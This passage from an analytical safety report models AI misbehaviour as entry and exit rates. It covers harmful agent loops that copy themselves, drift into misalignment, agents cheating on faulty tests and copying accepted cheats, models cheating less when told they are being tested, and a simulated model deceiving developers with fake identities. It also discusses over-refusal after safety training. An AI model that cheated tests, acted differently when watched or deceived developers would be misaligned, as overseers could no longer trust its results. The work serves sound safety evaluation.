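Both accounts assume that the characters stay distinct, but training may blur them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code can damage a model's ability to keep characters apart, in addition to any shift towards darker ones. The fine-tuned models gave more extreme answers and were easier to influence, which fits this idea but doesn't rule out a shift alone. If the characters do merge, the harmful and ordinary modes may no longer be separate sets of states, and a two-mode chain would be the wrong model.

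### Rare loops at a very large scale

A forum post, *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale*, argues that even a tiny chance of entering a self-sustaining harmful state matters when AI systems run in loops and read their own output. In its example, one output in 100,000 is bad. After most bad outputs, the model detects the problem at the next step and stops. But one in 100,000 bad outputs works like a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) on the next step and the one after that, so one output in 10 billion starts a stable loop.

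The arithmetic on testing is correct. A billion test prompts have only a 9.5% chance of producing a loop, while a system that handles 10 billion prompts a day produces about one every day. How much these loops matter depends on how long they last, which the post assumes rather than measures. Loops would cause as many bad outputs as isolated failures only if they lasted 100,000 outputs on average. At 1,000 outputs each, they would increase the number of bad outputs by 1%. That number is an incomplete measure of danger, though, because a system that pursues a harmful plan over 1,000 steps can do things that 1,000 unrelated bad outputs can't.

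The post then describes a hypothetical loop that starts copies of itself. A Markov chain for a single agent can't model this, because the number of harmful agents can grow. If each loop starts an average of R others before it ends, and R is below 1, one loop leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) loops in total, counting itself, or 10 for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can grow without limit. One commenter objected that such loops would use up the customer's budget and shut down, which amounts to an exit rate set from outside. Another replied that the customer might not notice if the loops also kept doing useful work.

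Harmless loops do occur. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small language models that repeat a tool call just after seeing it fail. In the worst task, an agent made the same failing call six times. When the researchers blocked exact repeats, it made the same call with extra material, such as pieces of the error message. A monitor that looked only for identical calls would have recorded an exit from the loop. The example illustrates how a model's own output can keep it in a loop, but six steps are far fewer than 100,000, and the researchers picked this example because it had the most repeats.

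In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider a similar trap over a longer timescale, where each step is a change to the system, such as further training or a longer memory. Developers fix only the misalignment they detect, so detected misalignment has a high exit rate, while undetected misalignment has an exit rate of zero and accumulates. If each change carried a fixed 1% chance of drift, 37% of systems would still be aligned after 100 changes and almost none after 1,000.

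Alignment declines much more slowly if systems drift at different rates. In a simulation of 10,000 agents, developers replaced the misaligned agents they caught with new ones that resembled the current population. Agents that drifted quickly were soon removed, and alignment fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rate of decline depended strongly on how common slow-drifting agents were at the start. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents, partly because DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was not trained to be harmless or honest, produced mostly benign reasoning. They leave open whether it will hold for more capable systems.

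### Which explanation fits which case

The table applies the comparison to the cases in this section and to three from earlier sections.

| Case | Explanation the evidence favours | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Traps in BERT's text editing | Metastable modes | Whether agents have similar traps |
| Sleeper agents | Trigger, by design | Whether harm outlasts the trigger |
| Misalignment in contexts like the training data | Trigger that raises the chance of harm | Whether harm outlasts the cue |
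| Runs of refusals in series of similar questions | Mostly the questions, with some effect of history | How large the effect of history is |
| Agents that stray from a successful path | Slips that build on each other | Whether harmful acts follow the same pattern |
| Collapse in larger tasks | Threshold, or a rising rate of slips | Whether agents recover when the load falls |
| Refusals for the rest of a session after a copyright violation | A state that lasts at least several minutes | Whether it ever ends without a new session |
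| Bing's lasting rudeness | Undecided between a sticky character and evidence in the context | The exit rate, and whether it falls as the rude stretch grows |
| Self-sustaining harmful loops | None, since nobody has documented one | Whether they occur, and how long they last |

The clearest metastable modes are in BERT, where the trapped text is harmless. The evidence on sleeper-like misbehaviour points mainly to triggers, which a large spectral gap does not rule out. No experiment discussed here has started harmful behaviour with a cue, removed every trace of the cue, and then followed the agent long enough to measure an exit rate. Models with known cues, such as the one trained on poisonous fish recipes, would be good first subjects for this experiment because testers can produce the harmful reply within a few dozen attempts.

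## Setting test lengths, session resets and training targets

A developer can use estimated entry and exit rates to decide how long to run tests, how often to start a new session and what to train for. The earlier agent with long episodes has an entry rate of a = 0.00001 per turn and an exit rate of b = 0.00999, so its gap γ is 0.01, its relaxation time is 100 turns and its prevalence π is 0.1%. At 10 million turns a day, it starts about 100 harmful episodes daily, with about 10,000 harmful turns in total.

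### How much a session reset saves

Suppose every session starts in ordinary behaviour. The chance that the agent is harmful at turn t is then π(1 − (1 − γ)^t). To find the share of harmful turns in a session of n turns, average this over turns 1 to n. The powers of 1 − γ form a geometric series, and the result is

harmful share = π × [1 − (1 − γ)(1 − (1 − γ)^n) / (nγ)].

With n = 100, the fraction in the brackets is 0.99 × 0.634 / 1 = 0.628. That leaves 37.2% of the prevalence, or 0.037%.

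| Session length | Harmful share | Harmful turns per day | Mean harmful turns per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.005% | 534 | 5.3 |
| 100 turns | 0.037% | 3,724 | 37 |
| 1,000 turns | 0.090% | 9,010 | 90 |
| Endless | 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 |

The agent starts about 100 episodes a day in every row, because the entry rate is the same and nearly all turns are ordinary. Resets only cut the episodes short. They help a lot when sessions are much shorter than the relaxation time, but resetting every 1,000 turns removes only a tenth of the harmful turns.

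The calculation assumes that a reset clears whatever keeps the agent in the harmful mode. If a memory file carries the mode into the next session, the chain continues as if there had been no reset, and the harmful share is 0.1% however short the sessions are. In between, suppose the mode survives each reset with probability s. A session then starts in the harmful mode with probability x, which is s times the chance that the previous session ended there:

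x = s × [π + (x − π)(1 − γ)^n].

Solving for x and averaging over the session as before gives these harmful shares:

| Session length | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.005% | 0.014% | 0.049% | 0.1% |
| 100 turns | 0.037% | 0.062% | 0.091% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 turns | 0.090% | 0.095% | 0.099% | 0.1% |

With s = 0.9, a reset every ten turns ends a tenth of the episodes still under way, or about 1% per turn. This roughly doubles the exit rate, so the harmful share halves instead of falling by a factor of 19.

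One experiment measured how much a session reset reduces cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When these agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no earlier submissions. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated. About 7 points of the 38-point increase therefore remained after the reset, and with groups of 84 or 168 agents, a 7-point difference could easily be chance. Notes that spelled out the cheat might preserve more of the increase.

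Starting a new session doesn't clear a shared record. When the record of teammates' work included an accepted cheat, 94% of Vaid's agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats and the record marked them as rejected, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. A developer who resets an agent after bad behaviour should therefore also remove the bad example from the record.

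### How long a test should be

The chance of seeing the agent enter the harmful mode depends more on the total number of ordinary turns than on how the tester divides them. The tester needs about 300,000 turns (3/a) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one entry. If the entry rate is constant, 30,000 tests of 10 turns work as well as 300 tests of 1,000. The deployed agent completes 300,000 turns in 43 minutes, so even a large test may produce fewer episodes than the first hour of use.

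The length of each test matters more for estimating the harmful share. By the formula above, tests of 10 turns would give a share of 0.005%, so a developer who then deployed the agent in endless sessions would underestimate the harm by a factor of 19. For long tests, the shortfall as a fraction of the prevalence is roughly the relaxation time divided by the test length, so getting within 10% takes about 1,000 turns per test and getting within 1% takes about 10,000. Tests can be shorter if the developer runs each one past 460 turns and counts only the turns after that, when just 1% of the effect of the ordinary start remains.

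Tests also have to be long enough to catch entries that happen only late in a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends evaluation runs as long as those in deployment. It also reports that models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training this ability helped them stay aligned for longer. An entry rate estimated from short tests could therefore be too low.

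For seeded runs, which measure how long episodes last, 460 turns would be enough, because about 99% of this agent's episodes end by then.

### Fewer episodes or shorter ones

A developer can reduce prevalence by making entries rarer or exits faster. When harm is rare, prevalence is close to a/b, so halving the entry rate a has almost the same effect on it as doubling the exit rate b. The two changes have very different effects on long episodes. The table assumes that sessions never end.

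| | Original agent | Entry rate halved | Exit rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Episodes per day | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Mean episode length | 100 turns | 100 turns | 50 turns |
| Chance that an episode lasts at least 300 turns | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.24% |
| Episodes of at least 300 turns per day | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.24 |

An episode lasts at least k turns with probability (1 − b)^(k−1). Doubling b roughly squares this probability, so episodes of 300 turns or more fall from five a day to about one every four days.

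The better choice depends on how many turns the harm takes. Some harm needs only one action. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was still using. For harm like this, halving the entry rate halves the number of incidents, but doubling the exit rate does not prevent the first harmful action of an episode.

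Other harm takes sustained effort. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulations in which the model created fake identities and used them to deceive developers. Such a campaign needs many steps, so ending it early could prevent most of the damage.

For this agent, the two options are equally good if the harm takes about 69 turns in the harmful mode, which is the median length of an episode. If the harm takes longer, doubling the exit rate prevents more of it. For a harm that takes 300 turns, a reset after 100 turns works even better, because no episode can last 300 turns unless the harmful mode survives the reset.

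The exit rate for long episodes is the one that matters. In the agent with slips and entrenched episodes, a change that ended every slip after one step would not shorten the entrenched episodes. The developer should check the share of episodes that exceed the dangerous length as well as the average length.

### Reading a published rate

Public figures on misbehaviour rarely include entry and exit rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. That average is 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

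Suppose that every run has n steps and starts in ordinary behaviour, and that the entry rate is constant. The published rate R is then

R = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

The exit rate doesn't appear in this formula, and recovering the entry rate requires n. The table shows what a rate of 8.0% could mean for three assumed run lengths.

| Steps per run | Implied entry rate | Harmful share if episodes last one step | Harmful share if episodes last until the run ends |
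|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.42% | 0.41% | 4.3% |
| 200 | 0.042% | 0.042% | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0042% | 0.0042% | 4.1% |

An agent that cheats in 8% of its runs could therefore spend anything from 0.004% to 4% of its steps cheating. For the same reason, per-run rates can be compared only between runs of similar length. The agent with long episodes would misbehave in 0.01% of 10-turn runs, 0.1% of 100-turn runs and 1% of 1,000-turn runs.

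The constant entry rate is doubtful too. An average of 8% over 25 scenarios could mean an 8% rate in each, or cheating every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23. The second pattern would suggest that something in the task triggers the cheating. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives an example from another benchmark, where Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments but cheated enough in two of them to bring the average to about 10%.

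The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, but if models do behave better when they know they are being tested, an entry rate estimated from tests may be several times too low for deployment.

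A single model's cheating rate can vary widely between benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of Vaid's 84 trials where an accepted cheat was visible, in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's tests according to Faisal, and in about 30% of runs on peralice's benchmark. Sampling error explains only part of this variation, since the interval Faisal gives for the Gray Swan figure, 1.2% to 7.8%, is well below 30%.

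Readers also have to check what the percentage is a share of. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the standard prompt, the average model passed 41.5% of tasks but solved 26.1% without cheating. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of passes but 15.4% of all attempts. Earlier audits of similar logs found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered different models and used different detection methods, so the denominator explains only part of the difference.

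To calculate entry and exit rates, a reader would need:

- the number of steps in each run, and whether it began in ordinary behaviour;
- a label for every step, or at least the number of ordinary steps, harmful steps, entries and exits;
- whether the agent was still misbehaving when the run ended;
- separate results for each scenario;
- how often the monitor misses harm or raises a false alarm;
- the full prompt, and anything the agent keeps from one run to the next.

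Some testers may already have most of this data. The monitor in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* labels individual actions as well as whole runs, but the published chart shows only the percentage of runs with attempted cheating. AISI treats these percentages as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Models sometimes tried several methods in one run, and the action labels could show whether these attempts formed one long episode or several short ones.

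### Training until refusal is nearly absorbing

Developers can also change the transition probabilities by training. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, propose training a model until refusal becomes nearly absorbing, so that once it starts to refuse, it almost never goes on to write harmful text. They treat the model as a token-level Markov chain and define safety by the chance that it ever reaches a harmful state:

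chance of ever reaching harm = p₀ (I − Q)⁻¹ h.

p₀ lists the starting probabilities of the non-harmful states from which harm is reachable, Q contains the transition probabilities among those states, I is the identity matrix, and h lists the chance of moving from each state to a harmful one at the next step. (I − Q)⁻¹ equals I + Q + Q² + …, so it gives the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying these expected visits by h gives the chance of harm.

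Suppose that at each token, a model writing an answer continues with probability 0.98, starts to refuse with probability 0.018 and becomes harmful with probability 0.002. If refusal is absorbing, Q is the single number 0.98. The model makes 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 visits to the writing state on average, and the chance of harm is 50 × 0.002 = 10%.

Making refusals last longer can't reduce this 10%, because in these cases the model never refuses. Doubling the chance of starting a refusal would reduce it to 5.3%.

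The formula also shows why a nearly absorbing refusal state is much weaker than an absorbing one. Suppose the model leaves refusal and resumes writing with probability 0.01 per token. If the text never ends, the chance of eventually reaching harm is 100%, and it takes 1,400 tokens on average. Reducing the exit rate to 0.0001 raises the average to about 90,500 tokens, but the chance is still 100%. Kao and colleagues avoid this by assuming that refusal is absorbing, either because the reply ends there or because the model can't move on. But their theorem shows only that the chance of leaving is at most δ per step, and in the appendix they treat the chance of harm as proportional to δ. With δ = 0.01, a model could leave refusal within 300 tokens 95% of the time.

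Ending the reply solves the problem only until the user writes again. In the conversations that Simhi and colleagues studied, runs of refusals lasted about nine turns on average, so refusal was far from an absorbing state.

The training argument has a more basic problem. Kao and colleagues start from a matrix Q₀ and change it with a fixed bias matrix B, a learning rate α and a discount factor γ (not the spectral gap here). The stated update is

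Q_t = Q₀ + αγ^t B,

but the proof adds up the changes from all the steps:

Q_T = Q₀ + α(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T) B.

In their example, refusal initially continues with probability 0.7 and ends with probability 0.3. The bias adds to the first number and subtracts equally from the second. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires

T > ln(δ(1 − γ)) / ln γ − 1 = 64.56,

or 65 training steps. It also requires α to be above 0.08, so they choose 0.081. The next table compares the stated update with a running total, which matches the matrices they print for the first two steps.

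| Training step | Refusal continues, stated update | Refusal continues, running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 0.839 |
| 5 | 0.748 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.743 | 1.042 |
| 65 | 0.700 | 1.428 |

Under the stated update, the effect of training fades until refusal is as likely to stop as it was at the start. Under the running total, refusal reaches the target after five steps, but from the sixth step its "probability" of continuing is above one. (The proof's sum has one extra term, which raises the last figure to 1.51.) The 65 steps are therefore the time the total takes to stop growing, not the time refusal takes to become nearly absorbing.

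Kao and colleagues acknowledge the impossible values and repair them by setting negative entries to zero and rescaling each row to add up to one. In the example, this makes refusal absorbing from step six, because the repair removes the only transition out of it. In the detailed proof, they instead choose α so that the total approaches one, but this requires α to be 0.03, which the theorem's condition rules out.

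Their numerical test is inconclusive. In a four-state chain, the chance of leaving refusal fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 updates. But the test used γ = 1, whereas the theorem requires γ to be below one, and its formula for the number of steps is undefined at γ = 1.

The experiments with real models are more useful, but they test a training method, not the theorem. Google's Gemma 2B had an average safety score of 0.35 before this training. Its score was 0.42 after training on refusals at the start of a reply, 0.46 with refusals at varying depths, and 0.61 with data that rotated the order of the phrases. A one-billion-parameter model assigned the scores, and nobody measured how often the trained models left a refusal. The results suggest that where refusals appear in the training data matters, but they don't support a target of 65 steps or any other number.

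Making refusal near-absorbing, if training could do it, would also make the model refuse the harmless question that comes next. Safety training can already greatly increase unnecessary refusals. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while two safety-trained versions of it refused 41.2% and 36.4%.

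Sticky refusal may not last through later training either. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) finds that models begin their replies to harmful requests with a few stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to these requests began with the same four words. The paper raises the possibility that such fixed responses are as easy to overwrite as they are to learn. If so, a developer would have to estimate the rates again after each round of fine-tuning.

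The exit rate from harmful behaviour is a more direct training target. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) searches for the point in a reply from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, then trains it to return to refusal from there. Both methods work within a single reply, so they may not shorten an episode that a memory file sustains over many turns. A tester could check this by starting the model in the same harmful states before and after training and comparing how many runs are still harmful after 300 turns.
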